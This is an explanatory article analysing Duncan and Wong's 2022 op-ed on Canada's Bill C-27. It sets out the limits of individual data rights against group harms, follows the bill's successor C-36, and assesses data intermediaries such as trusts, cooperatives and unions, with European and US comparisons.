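# "Data rights will not save democracy": Jamie Duncan and Wendy H. Wong on the limits of individual data rights

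## What is the essay, and what was it responding to?

*Data rights will not save democracy*, by Jamie Duncan and Wendy H. Wong, is a short opinion essay from October 2022 about Canadian privacy law. Duncan and Wong argue that Bill C-27, then before Canada's Parliament, protected individuals but ignored the harm that data collection does to groups and to democracy. They propose that the law recognise data intermediaries, organisations through which people pool their data and bargain collectively with companies.

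The Globe and Mail, a national newspaper, published the essay as an op-ed on 22 October 2022. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre for research on technology and society, later republished it. The government had introduced the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* on 16 June that year. Duncan and Wong expected the bill to move through Parliament within the year, so they were asking for changes while members could still make them. The bill did not become law, according to its page on openparliament.ca.

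Duncan was at the time a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto's Centre for Criminology and Sociolegal Studies, with a thesis on how five English-speaking countries share information for border security and immigration control. Wong was a professor of political science at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus and a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. She researched human rights and organisations, especially why people choose to act collectively and what happens when they do, which is close to the question she and Duncan raise about privacy law in the op-ed. Both returned to the subject in 2023, Wong in the book *We, the Data* and Duncan in a journal article. Duncan told the criminology centre that the article was "a bit of a reaction" to the same bill.

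### Data rights and informed consent

Data rights are an individual's legal rights over the data that organisations hold about them. In *Data protection beyond data rights*, Duncan (2023) includes the rights to see the data, to correct or delete it, sometimes to move it elsewhere, and to object to what an organisation does with it. Under a law that grants these rights, someone who has ordered groceries through an app for three years could ask the company for a copy of their record, make it fix a wrong address, demand deletion, or have their purchase history sent to a competitor. Each step depends on that person knowing about the record and making the request.

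Duncan links the rise of these rights to datafication, the turning of everyday behaviour into digital data that organisations collect, analyse and act on. This behaviour can be a purchase, or a pause over a film's thumbnail that a streaming company logs and uses to decide what to show next.

The best-known statement of data rights is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights of access, rectification, erasure, portability (the right to transfer data) and objection. The GDPR has influenced laws outside Europe for commercial as well as moral reasons. The EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose laws it judges adequate, so a government that wants its companies to handle European data has a reason to copy European rules. The think tank CEPA lists Brazil, Kenya and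 Sri Lanka among the countries that took the GDPR as a model. The copies are not exact. New Zealand's 2020 act, which CEPA also traces to the GDPR, does not include the rights to portability and objection.

Privacy laws of some kind are now close to universal. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counts 172 countries by March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973. An average of 5.4 countries a year have been added since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year over the whole period. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey count fewer in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. Both counts include many laws older than the GDPR, so neither directly measures its influence. The United States has no national privacy law, but individual rights dominate the proposals there too. Waldman (2022), in *Privacy's Rights Trap*, called them the backbone of every American privacy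 bill of the preceding several years. Waldman attacked that approach in the essay, which was published within a month of the op-ed, so Duncan and Wong were not alone in their doubts.

Data rights build on the older idea of informed consent. In privacy law, this means that an organisation tells people what data it wants and why, and gets their agreement, before it collects, uses or shares their data. The theory is that people who know the terms can decide for themselves whether the exchange is worth it. Data rights let them check on the organisation afterwards or change their minds.

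### PIPEDA, the law the bill would have replaced

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law is the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA. It covers what organisations do with personal information during commercial activity and defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have similar laws that apply in place of PIPEDA to most businesses within those provinces.

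According to Savoie and Thibodeau (2020), in *Canada's Federal Privacy Laws*, PIPEDA's ten privacy principles began as a voluntary code drafted by a committee of consumer, business, government, labour and professional representatives. The code became a national standard in 1996. Parliament then took the rare step of putting its text into a statute, which came into force in stages between 2001 and 2004. Parts of PIPEDA still read like advice. For example, it says organisations "should" destroy, erase or anonymise information they no longer need, and a separate section explains that "should" indicates a recommendation, not an obligation.

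Consent is central to PIPEDA. Since 2015, it has been valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the people giving it understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. That standard is demanding on paper, but the law also accepts some forms of consent that require little or no action. One of its own examples is a form with a box that people can tick to stop an organisation from giving their names to others. The organisation may assume that anyone who leaves the box empty has consented.

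A House of Commons committee had heard doubts about consent before the op-ed, during its review of PIPEDA in 2017 and 2018. Some witnesses called meaningful consent online somewhat illusory, because companies bury their terms in long, vague documents and offer them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Business representatives objected that the consent model could hold back innovation. Savoie and Thibodeau report that most witnesses still wanted to keep consent in some form, and that the committee recommended strengthening it. Duncan and Wong are also sceptical of consent, because they think it is unreasonable to expect most people to foresee the consequences of agreeing to share their data.

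The other longstanding complaint was about enforcement. The Privacy Commissioner, who oversees PIPEDA, can investigate a company and try to persuade it, but someone has to go to the Federal Court to get a binding order. Trade was also a concern, because the European Commission had recognised PIPEDA as adequate in 2001 under the EU's earlier privacy rules and was due to reassess Canada against the GDPR.

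### What Bill C-27 proposed

The government's first attempt at a full replacement, Bill C-11, died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022) revived most of its content and added rules for artificial intelligence. One of the bill's three acts, which the op-ed does not discuss, would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties. The other two were the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

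The CPPA would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. Duncan and Wong describe it as a law that would grant Canadians rights to access, erase, correct and transfer data about them. That is accurate, but it makes the change sound larger than it was, because PIPEDA already let people access their data and correct errors. Of these rights, only erasure on request and transfer were new, and both had limits. The comparison below draws on PIPEDA's text and on *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* by three parliamentary analysts, Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022).

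| | PIPEDA | CPPA as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes | Yes, plus an explanation of automated decisions with a significant impact on the person |
| Correction | Yes | Yes |
| Erasure | Deletion as one way to fix inaccurate data; otherwise only a recommendation to destroy data no longer needed | A right to "disposal" on request, with exceptions; the company could anonymise the data instead of deleting them |
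| Transfer | None in force; a 2026 amendment that would add it was still waiting to take effect in May 2026 | Only between organisations under a "data mobility framework", with the details left to regulations |
| Commissioner's powers | Investigation, persuasion and recourse to the Federal Court | Binding orders, and recommendations to the tribunal on penalties |
| Maximum fine for an offence | $100,000 | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is higher |

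The CPPA would have kept consent as the default and required companies to explain their data collection in plain language, including any reasonably foreseeable consequences. But it would also have widened the exceptions, allowing companies to collect or use data without a person's knowledge for certain business activities, or where they had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed the likely adverse effects on that person. Neither exception would have covered data collected or used to influence the person's behaviour or decisions. This limit is relevant to Duncan and Wong's complaint about the use of personal data to predict and steer what people do, although companies could still have done this with consent.

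Whether or not individuals asserted their rights, the CPPA would have required companies to run privacy management programmes, collect no more data than they needed, and handle it only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Duncan and Wong say little about these duties. Calling the CPPA a data-rights law is therefore a fairer description of its emphasis than of the whole law.

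The op-ed relies on the concept of de-identified data, which are data about people with direct identifiers such as names removed. A file of pharmacy purchases without customers' names but with their postcodes and birth dates would be de-identified, though a determined analyst might still work out who some of the customers were. The CPPA's definition of de-identified data included that risk. The CPPA used "anonymize" for an irreversible change after which nobody could identify anyone by any means, and it did not apply to anonymised data.

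Under the CPPA, companies could use de-identified data for internal research, analysis and development without consent, and could pass them to public bodies such as hospitals and universities for "socially beneficial" purposes. They could not re-identify people, apart from a few permitted uses such as testing security. Most of the CPPA's provisions still treated de-identified data as personal information, but Charland and colleagues note that the sections on access, correction, disposal and transfer were among the exceptions. All four rights that Duncan and Wong list would therefore have stopped applying once a company had de-identified the data. The op-ed does not mention these exceptions, though they would have helped its case.

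AIDA covered private-sector artificial intelligence. Anyone responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, and anyone offering or running one would have had to publish a plain-language description of it. A minister could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, but it defined harm entirely in terms of individuals: physical or psychological injury, property damage, or economic loss. Duncan and Wong quote AIDA's stated aim of preventing "serious harm to individuals" as a sign of what the drafters had left out.

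Duncan and Wong are right about the definition of harm, but AIDA did address groups to some extent. Its rules on biased output covered decisions that put a person at an unjustified disadvantage on grounds listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race and sex. Even these rules applied only to adverse treatment of an individual. Neither act clearly covered harm spread thinly across a whole community or harm to an election.

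### A title harsher than the text

The essay is milder than its headline might suggest. Duncan and Wong call stronger individual rights "a welcome change" and credit such rights with giving people more control over their privacy settings, but argue that these rights are not enough. Their harshest criticism comes near the end, where they describe privacy laws in other jurisdictions as already dated and hard to enforce, and warn that copying them would put an unrealistic burden on individuals. They name the GDPR once, as the bill's model, and do not discuss its provisions. Duncan's later article makes the same argument at greater length, presenting intermediaries as a complement to individual rights rather than a replacement for them.

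The op-ed's argument is narrower than its title suggests, and it offers less support than one might expect for its claim about democracy. Duncan and Wong say that election manipulation and misinformation campaigns have shown the danger of data collection to democratic institutions, but they cite no case. They could have cited Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, which was the subject of two reports by a House of Commons committee in 2018. Their more concrete examples are mostly about money, among them businesses that charge some customers more than others, drivers who want to earn more from ride-hailing apps, and maple syrup producers who get a better price by negotiating as a group. These limits are normal for a newspaper piece about a single bill, written to persuade and with no room for footnotes.

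Duncan and Wong argue that data become valuable to companies in bulk and that companies can harm people without knowing who they are, so a law built around identifiable individuals will miss much of that harm. They propose letting people act through data intermediaries that negotiate with companies, interpret their terms of service and check that they keep their promises.

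## Why might individual data rights miss collective harms?

Duncan and Wong make three more claims against relying on individual rights, besides those about the value of data in bulk and harm without identification. They say that people cannot foresee what they are agreeing to, that laws protecting identifiable individuals encourage companies to harm groups instead, and that election manipulation shows democracy is at risk. A reader can accept some of these five claims and reject others. The claim about harm without identification is the strongest, and the one about elections is the weakest.

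### Value in bulk

The claim that one person's data have no value alone is too strong if taken literally, since a single medical file is valuable to a blackmailer and a week of someone's location data is valuable to a stalker. But much commercial use of data depends on comparing one person's data with other people's. A lender, for example, can make sense of one applicant's payment history only because other borrowers' histories show which patterns tend to end in default.

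Viljoen made the claim more carefully in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), a year before the op-ed. She argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people relate to one another across a population, and then apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant traits. She distinguishes "vertical" relations between a person and the company that collects their data from "horizontal" relations between that person and everyone else the data help classify. Contract and privacy law deal with the vertical relations and mostly ignore the horizontal ones.

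Viljoen criticises two popular kinds of reform on these grounds. Property-based proposals would let people sell their data, or the labour of producing them. Dignity-based proposals treat data as an extension of the self and strengthen people's fundamental rights over them. Both leave the decision to the person the data came from, even when the effects fall on others. Suppose a woman sells her fitness tracker's data for $20 and an insurer uses them to raise premiums for people of her age and postcode. Neither her payment nor her right to withdraw consent helps those people.

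Viljoen's theory supports the op-ed's account of the problem better than its proposed solution. She wants democratic institutions to govern data as a collective resource, partly to protect beneficial uses that individuals could otherwise veto, and she rejects maximising personal gain as the goal. Duncan and Wong prefer non-governmental organisations to "slow government regulations", and one advantage they cite is a better price for data. Viljoen also concedes that the GDPR's definition of personal data leaves some room for a less individualistic reading.

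### What better consent could not fix

Duncan and Wong object to informed consent because most people cannot anticipate its consequences. One possible response is that companies should explain themselves better. In their submission to the House of Commons industry committee, *Submissions on Bill C-27*, Bailey, Burkell and McPhail separate the problems that better explanations might fix from those they could not.

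Two of their five problems concern the person who consents. People agree to uses of their data that emerge only later, and harmless-looking data can reveal things they never meant to disclose, such as sexual orientation or political affiliation. Bailey and colleagues think a strong consent rule could address both. The other three problems concern people who were not asked for consent. One person's data can expose another individual, as when someone uploads a group photo. Combined data from many people can support inferences about a recognised group, such as an ethnic minority. It can also support inferences about a group created by an algorithm, whose members have no shared history and may not know the group exists.

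Economists call such side effects externalities, and Daron Acemoglu and colleagues modelled them in *Too Much Data*. Once other users' data have revealed most of what a platform wants to know about someone, that person gains little by withholding their own, so the price of data falls and people share more than is good for users as a whole. The model is theoretical and not based on measurements of a real market. Still, its argument would serve the op-ed better than the one Duncan and Wong chose, because it applies even to people who understand exactly what they are agreeing to.

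### Harm without a name

Duncan and Wong use price discrimination as an example of harm that doesn't require identifying anyone. A business only needs to know that customers with certain traits will probably pay more, not who those customers are.

For example, suppose a shop sells one product to 1,000 customers. Group A has 400 customers who would pay up to $12, and group B has 600 who would pay up to $8. If the shop cannot tell the groups apart, it does best by charging everyone $8. Then its analysts notice that group A's members nearly all use one brand of phone. Without using anyone's name, the shop's website starts showing a price of $12 to customers with those phones and $8 to the rest. Revenue rises from $8,000 to $9,600. The extra $1,600 comes entirely from group A, whose members each pay $4 more.

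Data rights would do little for members of group A. One who got the shop to delete their purchase history would still see the $12 price on their next visit, because the shop drew the pattern from everybody's purchases and can tell their group from their phone.

Now change the sizes of the groups, so that A has 700 members and B has 300.

| | 400 in A, 600 in B | 700 in A, 300 in B |
|---|---|---|
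| Revenue if everyone pays $8 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Revenue at $12, when only A buys | $4,800 | $8,400 |
| Best single price | $8 | $12 |
| Revenue with group prices | $9,600 | $10,800 |
| Effect of group prices on A | Each member pays $4 more | None |
| Effect of group prices on B | None | Members can buy at $8 instead of going without |

With these numbers, a single price of $12 becomes the better choice once group A has at least 667 members. Group pricing then brings B's members into the market at no cost to A's members. At a group price of $7.50, the shop and group B would both be better off than under the single price.

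The op-ed's example therefore shows that companies can harm people they have not identified, but not that group pricing is generally harmful. The word "collective" is also hard to apply here, because the two groups have different interests. In the first case, A's members would want a ban on group prices and B's would be indifferent. In the second, B's members would oppose the ban. Anyone claiming to speak for all 1,000 customers would have to decide whose interests come first.

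### Does privacy law push harm onto groups?

Duncan and Wong go further and argue that the focus on identifiability gives companies a reason to shift harmful activities from individuals to groups. They give no example of a company doing this. Bill C-27 could plausibly have encouraged it, though, because companies that de-identified data would have been freed from several obligations, including the need to get consent for internal research. That would have made it easier to analyze groups than named people.

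But this claim is in tension with the claim that data is valuable in bulk. If companies were always mainly interested in patterns across populations, they did not need privacy law to push them toward those patterns. The law more likely leaves an existing practice alone than creates a new one.

Tessono makes the point in *Beyond Personal Information*, a 2023 policy memo on the bill, without assuming that companies will change their behaviour. Analysts can find unexpected groups of people with no previous connection, and can sometimes sort people into groups without realising it. These groups may not match any category that discrimination law protects, and their members may never learn why they got a worse offer. Tessono wanted the law to cover all data derived from human beings, including anonymised data. This would close the gap, but it would also cover a vast amount of harmless statistics,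 and the memo does not explain how a regulator would separate these from data that could cause harm.

### The claim about democracy

The op-ed's only evidence about democracy is one sentence on election manipulation and misinformation. Duncan and Wong do not say whether data-driven targeting changed anyone's vote, or how a commercial privacy law would have prevented the manipulation. Misinformation can also spread widely without anyone collecting data about its readers.

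Part of the problem comes from the scope of Canada's federal privacy law as much as from its focus on individual rights. The law covers commercial activity and has never given people comprehensive protection against federal political parties, which hold data on voters. Bill C-27 would not have changed that. Giving voters ordinary individual rights against parties would at least be a start.

Drawing on the political scientist Priscilla Regan, Bailey and colleagues describe privacy as producing public goods, because people who have it can participate more fully in public life, including by voting. If so, the loss of privacy can damage democracy even when no campaign manipulates anyone. The op-ed would have been stronger with this argument, although it too would need evidence about how much surveillance deters people from taking part.

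### Other laws, and weak enforcement

Privacy law does not have to address every harm, because other laws can address some of them. Human rights law already prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, whether or not the discriminator knows the victim's name. Canada's election law caps campaign spending and requires large online platforms that sell political ads to keep public registries of those ads. Consumer law can ban a pricing practice outright, regardless of consent.

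Two recent measures use consumer law against surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reports that Maryland has prohibited large food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to raise prices for individual shoppers, effective 1 October 2026. Manitoba's government introduced a bill in March that would apply a similar rule to retailers online and in stores. Both target price increases, but that may not be enough to stop the first shop in the example while sparing the second. The first shop could set its list price at $12 and offer group B a $4 discount. Customers would pay the same amounts as before, and a regulator would have to decide what the "real" price was.

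These laws also have gaps, so they answer only part of the op-ed's complaint. Discrimination law may not protect owners of a particular phone, and a rule about "personal data" may not cover a price that depends only on an anonymous visitor's device.

Ordinary privacy law can prevent some group harms. Bailey and colleagues cite a First Nations man whom a Canadian Tire store flagged as a shoplifter because of a faulty facial recognition match. British Columbia's privacy commissioner found that stores in the chain had broken the province's privacy law by using the technology. If the chain had not collected the data, it could not have used them to discriminate. This case suits individual privacy law, though, because a face identifies someone in a way that a phone brand does not.

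Weak enforcement of data rights probably explains much of the everyday misuse of identifiable data, but it cannot explain harms that the law permits. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, writes that privacy critics have for years seen weak enforcement as Canada's biggest shortcoming, given the lack of binding orders and serious penalties. Canada's experience under those conditions is therefore poor evidence of what individual rights could achieve. But even a regulator with unlimited funds would have had no power over data that fell outside the CPPA.

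### The end of Bill C-27

The bill stalled in committee study. Widespread criticism of AIDA and of the decision to bundle it with privacy reform slowed the whole package, according to *Bill C-36*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken. Prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session, killed the bill in January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Gowling WLG gives the date as 6 January.

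Bailey and colleagues had told the committee that consent was necessary but not sufficient, and asked it to amend the bill to address collective privacy and equality. Members adopted some significant changes before the bill died. They described privacy as a fundamental right, extended "personal information" to include inferences about a person, and loosened the definition of anonymised data. The government later carried these changes into its next bill. The changes help individuals or companies, but none gives groups any standing.

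### Bill C-36

Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osler, calls the new act substantially similar to the CPPA. The government did not include a separate law on AI, so AIDA's limited rules on biased output have no direct successor. In this respect, C-36 does less for groups than the bill Duncan and Wong criticised.

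Solomon presented the bill as a response to surveillance pricing, a practice close to the op-ed's own example. But the bill does not mention the practice by name, and Solomon said the aim was to stop individualised prices only where the harms outweigh the benefits, leaving loyalty programmes and promotions alone. The new regulator would set out the details in guidance. Until then, the main constraint is the general rule that companies may use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objects in *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* that such limits merely restate existing law. The standard is largely the same, but the bill adds a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

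It is unclear whether that rule would cover the shop in the example. One of the bill's factors for judging a purpose is whether the individual's loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits. Someone whose phone brand costs them $4 loses very little privacy, and their real complaint is about money. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the regulator must also consider "any other matter of general public interest" when it uses its powers. A regulator could use these provisions to address group harm, but their wording would not require it to.

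C-36 keeps the CPPA's approach to de-identified data, which would be exempt from all four data rights and could be used for internal research and development without consent. Osler thinks this use could include machine learning. The bill drops the CPPA's exception for sharing data for "socially beneficial" purposes. Anonymised data would fall outside the law, as under the CPPA, but C-36 relaxes the CPPA's absolute test and requires only that there be no reasonably foreseeable risk of identification in the circumstances. Fasken expects this to make anonymisation more practical for analytics and AI development, which produce group-level patterns.

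Individual data rights do cover some inferences. If a shop records in a customer's account that she probably belongs to a particular group, that guess becomes personal information about her. But the underlying finding that owners of a certain phone will pay more is not personal information, because it is not about any identifiable person.

The bill's central balancing test also omits group harm. The bill carries over the CPPA's "legitimate interest" exception to consent, and companies must still weigh their interest only against adverse effects "on the individual". The assessment they must carry out beforehand likewise covers effects on the individual. The bill also carries over the ban on using the exception to influence people's behaviour, which could matter for pricing if the regulator reads it broadly.

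People could sue for damages, but only after an official finding of a breach, a compliance agreement or a conviction, and few would go to court over $4. *Bill C-36* (2026), by the public-interest technology law clinic CIPPIC, says the right to sue looks compatible with class actions, in which many people pursue a claim together. It recommends that the bill say so clearly and provide for fixed damages. That would give people with small losses a modest collective remedy without requiring a new kind of organisation.

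Neither CIPPIC nor Fasken lists any provision that would recognise data intermediaries. The closest is a right to move data between organisations under "data mobility frameworks", which the government would define later by regulation. Nearly four years after the op-ed, its main request was not in the government's replacement bill.

Bill C-36 has progressed slowly. It was still at second reading in August, according to the official record, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, Geist (2026) includes privacy reform among the digital bills under debate in late October. C-36 also depends on another bill, C-34, to create the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner. Geist (2026), who appeared as a witness at a House of Commons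 committee, recounts in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* that the committee was still holding hearings on C-34 at the start of December.

Even if both bills pass, the new rules are years away. Officials expect to need 18 months to set up the regulator, and FIPA, a British Columbia privacy group, titled its post *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*. Geist counts seven steps between the bill and a working law, and expects no substantive change for Canadians until 2030 or later. PIPEDA, which Duncan and Wong described in 2022 as a law from a world without smartphones, remains in force.

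## Could data intermediaries do what the essay asks of them?

Duncan and Wong want intermediaries to bargain with platforms, explain the platforms' terms of service and check that platforms keep their promises. Explaining terms is the easiest of these jobs because it takes expertise and some money but not the platforms' cooperation. But someone who understands a bad contract may still have to accept it or go without the service. Checking a company's conduct requires access to its systems or records, which it has little reason to grant. The proposal is weakest on bargaining, which requires leverage.

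### Four kinds of intermediary

The op-ed mentions several models briefly. Duncan describes four of them at length in his 2023 article in the journal Internet Policy Review.

In a data trust, a trustee decides who may use the data and, in the stricter versions, has a legal duty to put the beneficiaries first. The op-ed's example is the "civic data trust" that Sidewalk Labs proposed for data collected in public spaces in a Toronto development it later abandoned. This is an odd model for a counterweight to Big Tech, because Sidewalk Labs was a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Trusts also have trouble when beneficiaries want different things. Duncan cites research on financial trusts which found that such conflicts expose trustees to liability and lead to worse decisions. His working example, at Johns Hopkins Medicine, governs how a network of hospitals and clinics shares information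 rather than bargaining on behalf of patients.

A data cooperative belongs to its members, who usually run it with one vote each. Driver's Seat collects data from people who drive for platforms such as Uber and shows them when and where they can earn the most. This is useful, but it helps drivers adapt to the platforms' terms rather than change them. Cooperatives also have to cover their costs. Eva, a Montreal cooperative, competes directly with ride-hailing companies that can save money by paying workers less and using data in ways that a cooperative's members might reject.

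Data unions are modelled on labour unions, with representatives who negotiate for the members. The Dutch Datavakbond hopes to bargain with Facebook and Google over the data of people in the EU. When Duncan wrote, it was offering members a privacy toolkit and lobbying for new laws. Its weak point is that no platform has to recognise it. Duncan calls the data union model "largely unrealised".

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, make decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Members typically vote with tokens, and in some DAOs those who own more tokens have more votes. Swash, a browser plug-in, sells users' browsing data and returns some of the profit to them, and a related DAO gives them a say in how Swash is run. Hackers have stolen from DAOs and manipulated their votes, but apathy may be a bigger problem. Duncan doubts that most people would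 take part in constant referendums about data, and those who don't read privacy policies are unlikely to read proposals for changing them.

Duncan described Driver's Seat, the Datavakbond and Swash as active in September 2023, but they may not be now, since projects like these can disappear quickly. He left another model, the data commons, out of his comparison because most examples served scientific research. The two exceptions he found both appeared to have closed.

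### What Duncan's article can show

Duncan compared what these organisations call themselves and how they claim to work, using academic literature for context. This is a reasonable way to survey a new field, but it shows more about the organisations' aims than their results. He did not measure whether members earned more, gave up less data or understood their choices better, and he says the effectiveness of intermediaries "remains to be seen".

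His main finding is that people with very different politics want collective control over data. The supporters he lists include MIT economists, Marxist performance artists, OECD experts and cryptocurrency entrepreneurs. He concludes that this partial consensus gives lawmakers an opportunity.

Duncan chose his examples partly for their political diversity, so they can show that support exists in many camps but not how common it is in any of them. The agreement is also shallow. Swash wants people to profit from selling their data, while the Data Workers Union, an art and advocacy project, wants the public to take over the dominant platforms, so a law that pleased one might well disappoint the other.

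Duncan claims less for intermediaries than the op-ed does. He says that none of the four is a "silver bullet", that they would add institutional complexity, and that catching a trustee who abuses the role would still take time and money. The op-ed mentions none of these drawbacks.

### Why would a platform negotiate?

Suppose a platform has 10 million users and earns $50 a year from each, or $500 million in total. An association with 20,000 members threatens that they will all leave unless the platform stops selling their location data. If they leave, the platform loses $1 million a year, or 0.2% of its revenue. If they stay but withhold their data, it probably loses even less, because it can infer much of the missing information from other users' data. To put 10% of revenue at risk, the association would need a million members who were all prepared to give up the service.

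Small groups can have more power when their data are hard to replace. A few hundred patients with a rare disease might matter a great deal to a drug company. But the op-ed is about ordinary users of large platforms, whose data are easy to replace.

Duncan and Wong's comparison with maple syrup producers supports a different conclusion from the one they draw. In Quebec, the centre of the industry, producers sell under a quota system, and a marketing board with legal powers handles most bulk sales, so they don't rely on voluntary solidarity. A buyer can't easily go around the board to find a cheaper producer, but a platform can carry on with the users who never joined an association.

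Labour law provides similar support. Duncan describes how couriers for the delivery company Foodora won the right to unionise in Canada in 2020. Foodora left the country and, under pressure from the union, paid about $3.5 million to people who had lost work. The couriers had a legal way to get their union recognised and could withhold labour that the company needed every day. Even so, they got compensation for lost jobs rather than better terms of work.

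An intermediary for ordinary users therefore needs either an enormous membership or a law that obliges companies to bargain. Duncan and Wong ask only for legal recognition, which would require a statute, although they prefer intermediaries to slow regulation. These positions are compatible if Parliament sets the framework once and private organisations do the continuing work, as with unions. But the framework would have to do much more than recognise intermediaries.

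Duncan and Wong write that Bill C-27 "presents barriers to collective action" but don't name any. The bill's limits on data rights are better described as barriers than its failure to mention intermediaries, since people can form an association without a privacy law's permission. A cooperative outside a data mobility framework could not have used the transfer right to collect its members' records, and members could not have pooled their rights over data that a company had de-identified, because they would have had none.

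### Whose interests?

Intermediaries can also create conflicts among the people they represent. Some members will want to be paid for their data, and others will want the company to stop collecting it. Members who share a goal can also end up competing with each other. If a drivers' cooperative tells everyone that drivers earn the most at the airport on Friday evenings, more of them will go there and each may get fewer fares.

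People outside the organisation can also lose. A data union could get its members a better price for their health data, but selling it would produce the same side effects that made individual consent inadequate, on a larger scale.

Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, raises a broader objection in *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse* (2023), which mainly addresses proposals to give groups rights over data under international human rights law. Group rights require deciding who belongs to the group, and people in power can exclude the minorities the rights were meant to protect. Governments can also claim to speak for the group. Lubin argues that China has used collective ideas such as sovereignty and non-interference to defend its repression in Xinjiang, where it has tracked Uyghurs and collected their biometric data.

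This objection is weaker against a cooperative that people can leave than against a state that claims to own its citizens' data. It would be stronger if a law let one organisation represent everyone in a category, such as all tenants or all members of an ethnic group, whether or not they had joined. Lubin, like Duncan, wants collective approaches to supplement individual rights. Keeping individual rights would at least give a member who disagreed with the group some protection against it.

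### Europe's experience with legal recognition

The European Union adopted a law on data intermediaries, the Data Governance Act, in May 2022, five months before the op-ed appeared, but Duncan and Wong do not mention it. In a later article, Duncan calls it the first legislation to enable data governance by third parties. From September 2023, intermediaries could pool people's data under the act, help them use their GDPR rights and negotiate terms collectively. They had to act in those people's best interests.

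However, the act gave intermediaries little power. Duncan notes that people still could not delegate their data rights to them, so an intermediary could advise a member on a deletion request but not take over the right to make one. The act also did not require platforms to negotiate.

Few providers seem to have registered. According to SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services*, a guide by an analytics vendor, 27 did, compared with the 100 to 150 expected. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes the market as small and at an early stage. Providers told officials almost unanimously that they struggled to find a sound financial model, because the act restricted the extra services they could sell. They also had to run the intermediary as a separate legal entity, which one mid-sized company said would cost it more than €1 million in overheads.

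The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) would repeal the act and move a lighter version of its rules into another law, the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, though the law firm Taylor Wessing explains that only registered providers could use the official EU label and logo. Providers could sell other services without creating a separate company, as long as they kept the functions apart, and governments could subsidise them.

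The Commission estimates that dropping the separate-entity rule would save providers up to €6 million a year and attract 21 to 36 new ones. Both figures assume 150 existing providers. If the true number is 27, the same method gives savings of about €1.1 million and only four to six new providers.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text before the proposal can become law. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees included new rules on intermediation in their joint draft in June. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

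Europe's experience only partly tests the op-ed's proposal, because the act also covered data sharing between businesses and imposed costs on intermediaries without giving them a right to bargain. Low registration could reflect burdensome rules, a lack of demand or both. But it is still evidence against the idea that intermediaries will flourish once the law recognises them.

### Adding a duty to bargain

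In *Toward Associational Data Rights*, Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026) propose a much stronger version for the United States. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, published the brief in August. Viljoen, the legal scholar whose relational theory supports much of the op-ed's diagnosis, is one of the brief's four authors. This unusual partnership fits Duncan's observation that collective data governance appeals across political lines.

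Under the brief's proposal, people, households, charities, small businesses and other groups could join Data Rights Associations. A regulator would certify an association to bargain with a company once it met one of several thresholds, such as having 25,000 members who use the company's products, or members who together generate $1 million of the company's annual revenue. An association could also qualify by showing serious and sustained harm to a community representative of a larger group.

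The company would then have to negotiate in good faith and supply relevant information. If talks failed, each side would submit a final offer and a neutral panel would choose one. Suppose an association asks for $10 a year per member, the company offers $2, and the panel thinks $5 is fair. If the panel picks the offer closer to $5, the company wins, but the association would have won by asking for $7. This rule gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers, although it is harder to apply to privacy terms, which can't be compared by a single number.

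This answers the objection about scale. On a platform with a billion users, 25,000 people are 0.0025% of the total and could not hurt the company by leaving, so their leverage would come from the law. American precedents include a 1922 act that let farmers bargain through cooperatives, and the organisations that collect royalties for musicians who could not enforce their performance rights alone.

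Cochrane and colleagues also deal with several gaps in the op-ed. Bargaining would cover information that reveals a pattern about a group even if nobody knows who its members are, so de-identifying data would not end a company's duties. Associations could demand independent checks on whether companies kept their agreements. Protections that could reasonably apply to everyone, such as a ban on selling certain data to brokers, would extend to users who had not joined.

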